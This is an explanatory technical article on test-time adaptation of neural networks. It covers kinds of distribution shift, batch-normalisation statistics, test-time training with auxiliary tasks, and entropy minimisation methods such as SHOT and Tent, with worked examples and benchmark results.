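# Test-time adaptation: adjusting a trained neural network during use, from image classification to scientific forecasting

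## What test-time adaptation changes and what it leaves fixed

Test-time adaptation methods adjust a trained neural network to the data it receives in use, without returning to its original training data. "Test time" is the field's term for the period after training. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers and have since applied them to physical simulations, time-series forecasts and weather models.

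A classifier that learned to name objects from clear photographs makes many more mistakes when it runs on a roadside camera in fog. Fog lowers contrast and hides texture, though a person would still recognise most of the objects. The clear photographs and their labels are the source data, the network as it stood at the end of training is the source model, and the foggy images are the target data. If the camera's operator uses the network unchanged, it is a frozen model, the baseline for every gain or loss in this field. With test-time adaptation, the operator instead uses the incoming foggy images, which have no labels, to adjust the network while it works.

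### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the source and target distributions of inputs x and labels y. Fog causes a covariate shift, which changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), so a dog in fog is still labelled a dog. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call covariate shift the most widely studied setting in test-time adaptation and include image corruptions, new sensors and changes of style in it.

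Under label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in winter but is more common. Because the classifier was trained when the disease was rare, it probably calls too many doubtful cases healthy, so the true rate is probably above 5%. Given the classifier's error rates on source data, one can estimate the true rate without any new diagnoses. If the classifier catches 80% of real cases and almost never flags a healthy patient, then 5% flagged means about 6.25% are ill. Lipton and colleagues extend this method to many classes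 by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input now has a different correct label. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the examples of soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States, and mental illnesses, whose diagnostic criteria change over the years. The chapter also explains why concept shift is so hard to correct. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats, the photographs would look the same, so no method that uses only photographs could detect the change, let alone correct for it. Correction requires labels, which in forecasting arrive only after the predicted period has passed.

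A method that assumes the wrong kind of shift can make systematic errors. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient has a cough. In an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, so a correction that holds p(pneumonia | cough) fixed, as covariate shift requires, will miss cases. Real shifts also often combine several kinds. A foggy road probably has fewer cyclists than a sunny one, so the images and the class frequencies change together.

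### What data each setting needs

Test-time adaptation has several close relatives, which differ in the data they use and in when they use it. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, the paper that introduced the name "fully test-time adaptation", compare four settings:

| Setting | Source data | Target data | What happens in training | What happens in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | supervised loss on the target data | nothing |
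| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised loss on the source data, plus a loss that compares source and target inputs | nothing |
| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | supervised loss and a self-supervised loss, both on the source data | the same self-supervised loss, on the target inputs |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | no change to the original training | an unsupervised loss on the target inputs |

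For the roadside camera, fine-tuning means that someone photographs fog, labels the pictures and trains the network on them. Domain adaptation needs no labels for the foggy photographs, but it needs the clear and foggy photographs together in one training run. Test-time training needs no foggy photographs in advance, but the classifier must be trained from the start on an auxiliary task as well, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The network can then practise that task on unlabelled foggy images during use. Fully test-time adaptation starts from a finished network, which can be one that the user downloaded and knows little about.

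Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for adapting without the source data. A company may release a model but withhold its training images for privacy or profit, and even if the images are available, processing more than a million of them again during use may take too much computation. Niu and colleagues note that fully test-time adaptation is more prone to learning from its own errors because it has neither source data to constrain the model nor an auxiliary task prepared for it.

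### What "without retraining" means

Test-time adaptation, as used here, may change some of the numbers inside a trained network, but it does not rerun the original training or return to the source data. In the fully test-time setting, the target data also has no labels.

How much of the network changes depends on the method. Some methods alter only the input image, or only the output. Others replace the means and variances stored in the network's normalisation layers, which are measured from the source data rather than optimised in training. Tent also updates the learned scale and shift in those layers, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Other methods keep the whole pretrained network (the backbone) fixed and train a small added module, an adapter. A few methods update every weight, including MEMO, which adapts to a single image by seeking a confident prediction across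 altered copies of it. Niu and colleagues recommend the smallest update that can capture the expected shift, since wider updates use more memory and time and let a bad training signal do more damage.

The ban on source data is not always strict either. Methods that Niu and colleagues call "source-light" keep a summary of the data, such as the average activations on source images, and steer the adapted network back towards it. These methods don't need the images during adaptation, but someone with access to the images had to compute the summary, so they do not work on every downloaded model.

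### Normalisation layers

Much of the early work changes only normalisation layers, so their arithmetic matters. Inside an image classifier, each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some feature appears at each position. A normalisation layer first standardises these numbers and then rescales them:

x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ, the normalisation statistics, are the mean and standard deviation of some set of values. The affine parameters, γ and β, are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training, with one pair per channel.

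The common types of normalization layer differ in which values they use to compute μ and σ. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write them all with one formula and vary only this set of values. The sets below are for a batch of 64 images, with 256 channels and a 14 by 14 grid of positions.

| Layer | Each mean covers | Values per mean |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | one channel, all images, all positions | 12,544 |
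| Layer normalisation | one image, all channels, all positions | 50,176 |
| Group normalisation, 32 groups | one image, 8 channels, all positions | 1,568 |
| Instance normalisation | one image, one channel, all positions | 196 |

(Transformers usually apply layer normalisation to each position separately, over the channels alone.)

Only batch normalisation mixes information from different images, and only it behaves differently in use than in training. During training, it computes μ and σ from the current batch and keeps a running average of both. In use, it applies the stored averages (*Spooky Action at a Distance*, 2025), so μ and σ are constants that describe the source data.

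Fog makes those constants wrong. Suppose one channel had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clear photographs, and fog lowers them to 1.2 and 0.25. A value of 1.45 is then one standard deviation above the foggy mean, but the stored constants turn it into (1.45 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −1.1, well below average. With γ = 1.5 and β = 0.2, the layer outputs −1.45, where the foggy statistics would have given 1.7. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which removes the feature.

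Replacing the stored constants with statistics from the target data is the obvious fix, but how well it works depends on the batch. Wu and He trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with 32 images per processor and then with 2. With batch normalisation, the error on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 23.6% to 34.7%, because two images give a poor estimate of a mean. With group normalisation, it was 24.1% for both batch sizes. That experiment concerned training, but statistics from a small batch of target images are noisy for the same reason, and a batch made up mostly of one class also biases them. Layer and group normalisation avoid both problems because they compute their statistics from each image separately. However, they store no source constants to replace, so a method that adapts these layers can adjust only γ and β.

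### Softmax probabilities and entropy

Without labels, a method needs some other signal to learn from, and the most common one is how certain the classifier is. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score zᵢ for each class i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The prediction entropy condenses these probabilities into one number, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

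For example, a network might score a clear photograph 3 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for fox. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.844 × 0.170 + 0.114 × 2.170 + 0.042 × 3.170, or about 0.52. In fog, the scores might move closer together, to 2, 1 and 1. The probabilities become 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the entropy rises to 0.98, close to the maximum for three classes, log 3 ≈ 1.10. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the maximum is about 6.9.

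Entropy can be calculated during use because it doesn't require the true label, but for the same reason it can mislead. If the animal in the clear photograph were a fox, the entropy would still be 0.52. Adapting a network to lower its entropy, as Tent does, therefore relies on confident predictions being mostly correct on the target data as well.

### The corruption benchmarks

To compare methods, researchers need shifts of known kind and strength. Most of the image work uses three datasets introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The datasets apply 15 algorithmic corruptions to images from existing benchmarks: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather-like effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each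 corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. ImageNet-C corrupts the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C corrupt the 10,000 test images in each of two smaller datasets, which have 10 and 100 classes. The corruptions vary from image to image, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions and supplied four others, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning. A test-time method updates the network on the same images used to score it, though without their labels, so its score is not directly comparable with that of a network that stays fixed during testing.

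Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error on each corruption across severities and express the total as a percentage of the total for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. A ResNet-50 with 23.9% error on clean images scores 66 on fog, meaning it makes about two thirds as many mistakes as AlexNet. Its average over all 15 corruptions is 76.7. Wang and colleagues instead report plain error rates, at the highest severity for the CIFAR sets and averaged over severities for ImageNet-C. Without adaptation, their 26-layer network misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C and 67.2% of CIFAR-100-C.

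These benchmarks are much less informative about newer models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with noise, blur and compression much like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection has already seen fog, so ImageNet-C hardly shifts its inputs, and recent models' scores bunch together near the top. The researchers built a replacement from six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of unrelated pictures, and these still separated the models clearly. A gain on ImageNet-C is good evidence about networks trained only on ImageNet, as most in the early adaptation papers were, but weaker evidence about models trained on web images.

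### When a method updates, and how long the change lasts

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) sorts methods by how the target data arrive. An offline method has the whole target set and may go through it several times before predicting. An online method receives a stream, sees each batch once and must predict immediately, although what it learned from earlier batches may help with later ones. A third kind adapts to a single batch, or a single image, independently of all others. Only the online and single-batch forms make sense for a roadside camera. Offline results tend to look better because the method sees all the target data before predicting. Tent's error on ImageNet-C, for example, was 44.0% online and 42.3% offline.

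How long an update lasts does not depend on how much data goes into it. Niu and colleagues call a method episodic if it resets its parameters to their source values at a fixed boundary, often after every input, and continual if it carries its changes forward. An episodic method cannot carry a mistake past a reset, but it has to adapt to fog again after each one. A continual method can use an hour of fog to improve its predictions on the next foggy frame. When the fog clears, though, it starts from parameters adapted to fog, and if it has been learning from wrong predictions, those errors remain in its parameters and can grow.

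Many experiments reduce this difficulty by resetting the model before each new corruption, which assumes that someone knows when the weather has changed. The order of the images also matters. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes four test streams, from easy to hard. The easiest has one fixed shift and well-mixed classes. In one intermediate stream the shift changes over time, and in the other certain classes dominate each batch. The hardest stream combines both complications and is closest to the camera's situation, where the weather changes and a queue of lorries can fill the frame for minutes.

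## 2016 to 2020: New normalisation statistics and auxiliary tasks

Fog in an image changes the mean and spread of a network's internal channels, so the statistics stored in its batch normalisation layers no longer fit. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed adaptive batch normalisation, which measures these statistics again on the target data and leaves every learned weight unchanged. They hypothesised that the weights hold information about labels, while the statistics hold the traits of a particular dataset.

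One experiment tested whether normalisation statistics carry traits of the dataset the images come from. A network trained on ImageNet processed batches of 64 images, each batch drawn from one of two collections with the same classes, the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing image search results. Using only the means and variances from one layer, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from. This worked in early layers as well as late ones, so correcting only the output layer would miss much of the shift.

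The method runs the target images through the network, computes each channel's mean and standard deviation over all of them, and standardises the channel with these values. The affine parameters γ and β stay fixed. The method needs no labels or gradients and has no settings to tune.

Li and colleagues used Office-31, a benchmark of pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon listings, a digital camera and a webcam. They trained on one source and tested on another. Accuracy averaged over the six pairings rose from 75.5% to 76.7%, but in three of the six it fell by up to half a point. The gains were much larger in cloud detection, where a network trained on pictures from one satellite had to mark clouds in pictures from two others. The overlap between predicted and true cloud, as a share of their combined area, rose from 39.0% to 64.5% for one satellite and from 14.5% to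 29.7% for the other. A new sensor changes the colours and value range of every picture in much the same way, and a new mean and variance can correct that kind of change.

### Results on ImageNet-C

Two groups applied the idea to ImageNet-C. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) noted that large systems already process images in batches for speed, so they recomputed the statistics on each test batch before predicting. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) studied how many images the method needs, and mixed training and test statistics when there were few.

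For n test images, their mixture is:

μ̄ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ²

The subscripts s and t mark the statistics of the source data and the test batch. The user chooses N, which works like a count of imaginary source images added to the batch. With N = 0 the layer uses only the test batch's statistics, and as N grows it approaches the corresponding layer of the frozen model.

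Suppose that a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the source data, but mean 2 and variance 0.25 on the test images. A value of 2.5 then standardises to:

- 2.5 with the stored statistics, which makes an ordinary value look extreme;
- (2.5 − 2) / 0.5 = 1.0 with the test statistics;
- (2.5 − 1) / √0.625 ≈ 1.9 with an equal mixture, for instance 16 test images and N = 16.

When Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics on all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, the ResNet-50's error score relative to AlexNet fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its plain accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Using only 32 images gave most of that gain. A single image lowered the score to 71.4 with N = 16, although the test statistics had a weight of only 1/17. Without any source statistics, the method needed about eight images to outperform the frozen model. All 25 network designs they tried improved,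 often by about ten points. Nado and colleagues reached a score of 60.28 with their own ResNet-50.

Schneider and colleagues concluded from these gains that the features the classifier relies on are still present in the corrupted images, but at the wrong offset and scale. Adjusting two numbers per channel could not have restored features that noise or fog had destroyed. The correction has to run through the whole network. When Nado and colleagues updated only the last normalisation layer, the results were worse than with the frozen model, because the misalignment of the earlier layers had already compounded. They also found that statistics from the first batch of a corruption worked nearly as well for all later batches with the same corruption.

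The method fails when the images have different kinds of shift, because one mean cannot correct for both fog and noise. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, the method reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. It can also reduce accuracy when there is little shift to correct. Nado and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original test set.

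Very large training sets also remove the benefit. The largest model that Schneider and colleagues tested was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and new statistics worsened its score from 45.7 with frozen statistics to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found the same with a model trained on 300 million extra images, which probably included pictures like the corrupted ones.

### Small batches and batches from one class

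If a channel's average varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over 100 images is typically off by 0.05 and the mean over four images by 0.25. With a single image and no source statistics, the layer subtracts each channel's average over that image, so a feature that fills the image and a feature that is missing from it both end up with an average of zero.

Batches from one class cause a different error, which adding more images of that class does not fix. Suppose a channel averages 3 on lorries and 0 on everything else. If one frame in ten shows a lorry, the batch mean is 0.3 and the lorries stand out. If every frame shows a lorry, the batch mean is 3, and subtracting it removes the evidence for "lorry". This dependence on the batch is also one cause of the collapse that later work found in methods that minimise entropy.

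Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, measured both problems and proposed a different mixture for every layer and channel. They set the weights once, after the original training and before use, in three steps:

1. They take a source image and an altered copy of it, and compute how the classification loss would change γ and β for each. Where the two gradients point in different directions, they treat the channel as sensitive to shift.
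2. They give each channel a starting weight α between 0 and 1, larger for more sensitive channels. A weight of 1 means test statistics only.
3. They tune the weights on altered source images with their labels, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. All other parameters stay fixed.

The resulting weights fall with depth, so early layers rely more on the test batch and deep layers more on the source statistics. Lim and colleagues attribute this to style, such as colour and texture, showing mainly in the early layers, while the deep layers carry content. Adapting to fog therefore requires new statistics in the early layers, whereas new statistics in the deep layers would mostly reflect which classes happen to be in the batch.

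Their formula for the variance has an extra term, α(1 − α)(μₜ − μₛ)², because pooling two groups with different means widens the spread. With this term, an equal mixture in the example above has variance 1.625 instead of 0.625, and the value 2.5 standardises to about 1.18.

The table gives error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. In the last column, the batches of 200 come from a test set sorted by class.

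| Statistics | Batch of 200 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 4 | Single image | 200, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored (frozen model) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Test batch only | 14.5 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 77.6 |
| Mixture of Schneider and colleagues | 12.2 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | not reported |
| TTN | 11.7 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 35.8 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error. TTN is the best of the four methods on large, mixed batches, but the simpler mixture beats it on single images. On sorted batches, TTN makes far fewer errors than using the test statistics alone, but still nearly twice as many as the frozen model. It also needs labelled source data to set its weights, so someone who has only a downloaded network cannot use it. Later methods recentre a network's features without changing its layers.

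### Test-time training

New normalisation statistics can correct only the mean and variance of each channel. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) updated the network's weights, using a training signal that needs no human labels.

Their network has a shared trunk, which consists of the early layers, and two heads that both take the trunk's output. The main head names the object. The auxiliary head solves a puzzle: the researchers turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the head classifies the angle. Whoever turns the image knows the answer, so every image supplies its own label. During the original training, the researchers add the two losses together and train all parts on the source data. When a test image arrives, the procedure is:

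1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and rotate them.
2. Compute the rotation loss and take a gradient step on the trunk. Repeat for ten steps, with fresh copies each time.
3. Classify the image with the updated trunk and the unchanged main head.
4. Return the trunk to its source values before the next image.

Training on the auxiliary task is meant to help the main task because the two may need similar features. To detect that a dog in fog is upside down, the shared trunk has to pick out its head and legs, which the main task also needs. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated weights. Both versions use group normalisation, since copies of a single image give poor batch statistics.

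The table shows error rates in per cent. The columns for corrupted data average the 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects only, frozen | 8.9 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 86.6 |
| Trained on both tasks, frozen | 8.1 | 33.3 | 30.9 | 85.6 |
| Test-time training, reset after each image | 7.9 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 83.6 |
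| Test-time training, online | 8.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 66.3 |

Adapting to a single image therefore helps only a little, adding about two points to joint training on each corrupted set. The online version gains much more, but its test was easy, with one corruption at a time and the images in shuffled order. Sun and colleagues also compared it with a domain adaptation method that had the whole unlabelled test set during training. The online version did better on 13 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They attribute this to the competing method having to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, while the online version no longer needs to work well on clean ones.

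The choice of auxiliary task affects whether the update helps. With rotation prediction as the task, the update raised accuracy on video frames of dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on frames of aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky often has no clear upright orientation.

The method is also slow. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass for every copy, so ten steps on a batch of 32 copies take about 640 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

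### The condition on the gradients

A short calculation shows when a step on the auxiliary task helps the main one. Let θ be the shared parameters, g_m the gradient of the main loss l_m, and g_s the gradient of the auxiliary loss. The update moves θ to θ − η g_s, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the main loss becomes:

l_m(θ − η g_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η ⟨g_m, g_s⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A small enough step lowers the main loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. With g_m = (3, 1) and g_s = (1, −1), the inner product is 2, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the main loss by about 0.2. With g_s = (−1, 1), the same step raises it by about 0.2.

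"Small enough" can be made exact. If the gradient of the main loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then:

l_m(θ − η g_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ + ½ L η² ‖g_s‖²

The loss is guaranteed to fall if η is less than 2⟨g_m, g_s⟩ / (L‖g_s‖²). Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses and then check it on their network, whose loss is not convex. Across 75 test sets (15 corruptions at five severities), the correlation between the inner product and the improvement in error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

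Nobody can check this condition during use, because g_m depends on the true label. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues, two of whom were on the original team, called this explanation "intuitive but shallow" because it replaces one unknown (the test distribution) with another (an auxiliary task whose gradients happen to agree with the main task's).

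Training a network on both tasks does not guarantee that updating it on the auxiliary task will improve the main one. *MT3* (2021) replaced rotation with a task that trains the network to give matching features to two altered copies of an image. Before any adaptation, the jointly trained network was 7.3 points more accurate on corrupted images than its rotation-based counterpart. The test-time update then lowered its accuracy by 0.5 points on average, and ten steps lowered it further. *MT3* therefore simulated the update during the original training, so that the network learned parameters from which a single step improves accuracy.

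### When the auxiliary task pulls the features away

The gradient condition covers one small step, and the inner product can change sign as the parameters move. In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) analysed how adaptation can then fail under a severe shift. The trunk maps the target images to a region of feature space where neither head has learned to separate anything. Gradient steps on the auxiliary loss move the features to where the auxiliary head is correct, but nothing in that loss keeps them on the correct side of the main head's boundary. The network can therefore become very good at the auxiliary task while getting worse at the main one.

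They reproduced this with a small network and points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to identify which side of a straight line it was on. The network did both almost perfectly until the researchers moved and rotated all the points. Across 150 such set-ups, ordinary test-time training worked well under mild shifts but quickly lost its effect as the shifts grew. In one severe case, it moved the decision boundary further from the correct position.

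How closely the tasks agree sets a limit as well. Suppose that adaptation runs so long that the features retain nothing about the main label except what the auxiliary label implies. Liu and colleagues show that, even if the overall distribution of features still matches the source, the accuracy on the main task is then:

Σₐ P(a) Σ_c P(c | a)²

Here a runs over the auxiliary labels and c over the main classes. With two classes that match the auxiliary label 90% of the time, the result is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. At 70% agreement it is 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

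TTT++ stores the mean and covariance of the source features once training ends. During use, it penalises any drift of the target features' statistics from the stored ones. A queue of features from recent batches makes the estimates steadier when batches are small. TTT++ also replaces the rotation task with contrastive learning, in which the network must give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to other images. In the severe crescent case, accuracy rose from 50% to 93%.

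CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of natural photographs collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 had the following error rates, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 |
| Test-batch statistics | 15.7 | 43.3 | 14.1 |
| Test-time training with rotation | 14.3 | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| Feature alignment only | 11.9 | 35.8 | 12.1 |
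| Contrastive task only | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| TTT++ | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 |

On the natural photographs, new statistics made results worse and alignment made no difference, so the whole gain came from the auxiliary task. The result in *MT3* suggests that some of that gain may come from better training rather than the update itself. A classifier's own predictions can also provide a training signal. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), methods that train on these predictions did better than both test-time training and new normalisation statistics, and they work on networks trained without a second head.

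### Masked images, video and text

Gandelsman and colleagues looked for an auxiliary task that suits almost any picture. They hid 75% of the patches of each test image and trained the network to fill them in. The trunk was a large vision transformer already trained on this task with ImageNet. After 20 gradient steps per image, accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity averaged 43.3%, against 32.1% for the frozen model. The method also improved accuracy on five classes that look much the same from any angle, where rotation prediction had lowered it. They explain the gain by arguing that a few steps from the source weights are a compromise between a frozen model, which is biased towards its source data, and learning from one image alone, which is too noisy. For a simplified linear model, they prove that some amount of adaptation is better on average than none.

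Later work changed what the network trains on. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), the network splits a single input into many small pieces, or tokens, and trains on each of them. The reconstruction task is itself learned in advance, so that training on it helps the main task. In *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026), which deals with long videos, the auxiliary head predicts the next frame instead of reconstructing the current one, and the prediction can be compared with the actual frame a moment later. Similarly, a language model can predict each next word of a long document, compare it with the actual word and take gradient steps along the way, which stores part of the document in its weights.

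## 2020 to 2021: Minimising the entropy of predictions

Entropy minimisation uses only the classifier's own predictions, without the second task that test-time training needs. The idea is older than test-time adaptation, and in its original form labelled examples constrained the training.

### Entropy as an addition to labels

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, studied training sets in which a few examples have labels and many do not. Unlabelled examples do not affect the likelihood of the known labels, so they help only if one assumes something about how inputs relate to classes. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated, in which case a good classifier should rarely be unsure. They trained a classifier to maximise:

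C = (log-likelihood of the known labels) − λ · (total prediction entropy on the unlabelled examples)

Examples near the boundary between two classes have the most uncertain predictions, so the entropy term moves the boundary towards regions with few examples. The weight λ controls how strongly it does so. λ was chosen by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out labelled examples.

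In one experiment, each class was a cluster of points in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 set-ups, a simple classifier had an error of 14.9% with the labelled points alone, 14.1% with the entropy term added, and 10.4% with every point labelled. In another experiment, Grandvalet and Bengio drew the class boundary through the middle of each cluster, so that their assumption was false. Cross-validation then gave a λ close to zero, and the error was about the same as without unlabelled data.

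The labels thus turned the entropy term off when it was of no use. In fully test-time adaptation, nothing plays that role.

### SHOT and the diversity term

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, adapted networks to a new kind of image using only the source model and unlabelled target images. Their method, SHOT, works offline and makes up to 15 passes through the target set. It keeps the network's final classifier fixed and trains all the layers before it, so that the features of target images fit this classifier.

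Entropy alone has an easy and useless minimum, in which the network gives every image the same confident answer. SHOT avoids it with a second term:

L = (average of H over the images) − H(p̄)

Here p̄ is the average prediction over the whole target set. The loss is low when each prediction is certain but the predictions differ from one another. With two images and two classes, if the network predicts (1, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for the other, the average entropy is 0 and the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so L = 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. If it predicts (1, 0) for both, L = 0. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5) for both, L = 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

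The table shows accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks. Office is the collection of office objects that earlier work on normalisation statistics used. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday object in four styles, including clip art and photographs. In VisDA-C, a network trained on rendered 3D models must recognise 12 kinds of object in real photographs.

| Training signal | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
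|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy only | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Entropy and diversity | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Entropy, diversity and pseudo-labels | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, minimising entropy alone did worse than leaving the model frozen, but adding the diversity term raised accuracy to ten points above the frozen model's. The diversity term assumes that all classes are equally common, since H(p̄) is largest when predictions are spread evenly across them. If a queue of lorries fills a roadside camera's view, the term pushes the model to classify some of them as something else. A similar trade-off may explain why, on VisDA-C, the two terms together raised accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 51.1% but lowered it on cars from 67.6% to 50.7%.

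The diversity term also does not identify the class of an individual image. Liang, Hu and Feng give the example of an image from the second of five classes with the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which the loss may sharpen to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). To reduce such errors, SHOT also trains on pseudo-labels, which come from the network rather than from a person. It computes the average features of each class over the target set, weighting every image by its predicted probability for that class. It then labels each image with the class whose average is nearest to the image's features, recomputes the averages from these labels, and assigns the labels once more. An image that the classifier narrowly misclassifies can still get the right label if its features are close to those of other images in its true class.

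### How Tent works

SHOT needs the whole target set in advance, and its designers also adjusted the original training, for example by softening the source labels. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that works on a finished network while the images are arriving. Tent, short for "test entropy", uses entropy as its only loss:

1. Before the first batch, Tent discards the stored normalisation statistics. It marks the affine parameters γ and β of every normalisation layer as adjustable and fixes all other weights.
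2. When a batch arrives, the network processes it, and each normalisation layer in turn computes μ and σ from that batch.
3. The network outputs its predictions for the batch.
4. Tent computes the average entropy of these predictions and takes one gradient step on γ and β.
5. The new γ and β apply from the next batch on.

The update comes after the prediction, so an image benefits from its own gradient only if the user runs the batch through the network again. Without that second forward pass, the only extra computation is one backward pass per batch. Wang and colleagues shuffled the images and used batches of 64 for ImageNet and 128 for the smaller datasets.

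Minimising the entropy of a single prediction always has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most likely class. Tent relies on the batch to prevent this, because all the images in a batch share the same γ and β, so any change has to suit many images at once. Tent therefore cannot classify images one at a time. It did work on single street scenes when the task was to label every pixel, probably because each image then gives many predictions.

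### What one gradient step does

The effect of the entropy loss on the scores of a single image follows from a short calculation. Write z_k for the raw score, or logit, of class k. The softmax function gives ∂pᵢ/∂z_k = pᵢ(1 − p_k) if i = k, and −pᵢp_k otherwise. Differentiating H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ then gives:

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ + 1)

Since Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = −H and the probabilities add up to one, this simplifies to:

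∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step with learning rate η changes z_k by +η p_k (log p_k + H). The change is positive only if log p_k > −H, that is, if p_k > exp(−H).

For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), H is about 0.90 and the threshold exp(−H) is about 0.41, so only the first class exceeds it. With η = 1, the three logits change by +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, and the prediction becomes about (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). The formula doesn't use the true label, so if the image belongs to the second class, the step lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.24.

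The threshold is never above the largest probability, so the leading class never loses, but other classes can gain too. In the five-class example from SHOT, the threshold is 0.24, and both the first class (0.4) and the second (0.3) gain, but the first gains three times as much. As the first class's lead grows, H falls and the threshold rises, until the second class is below it and starts to lose.

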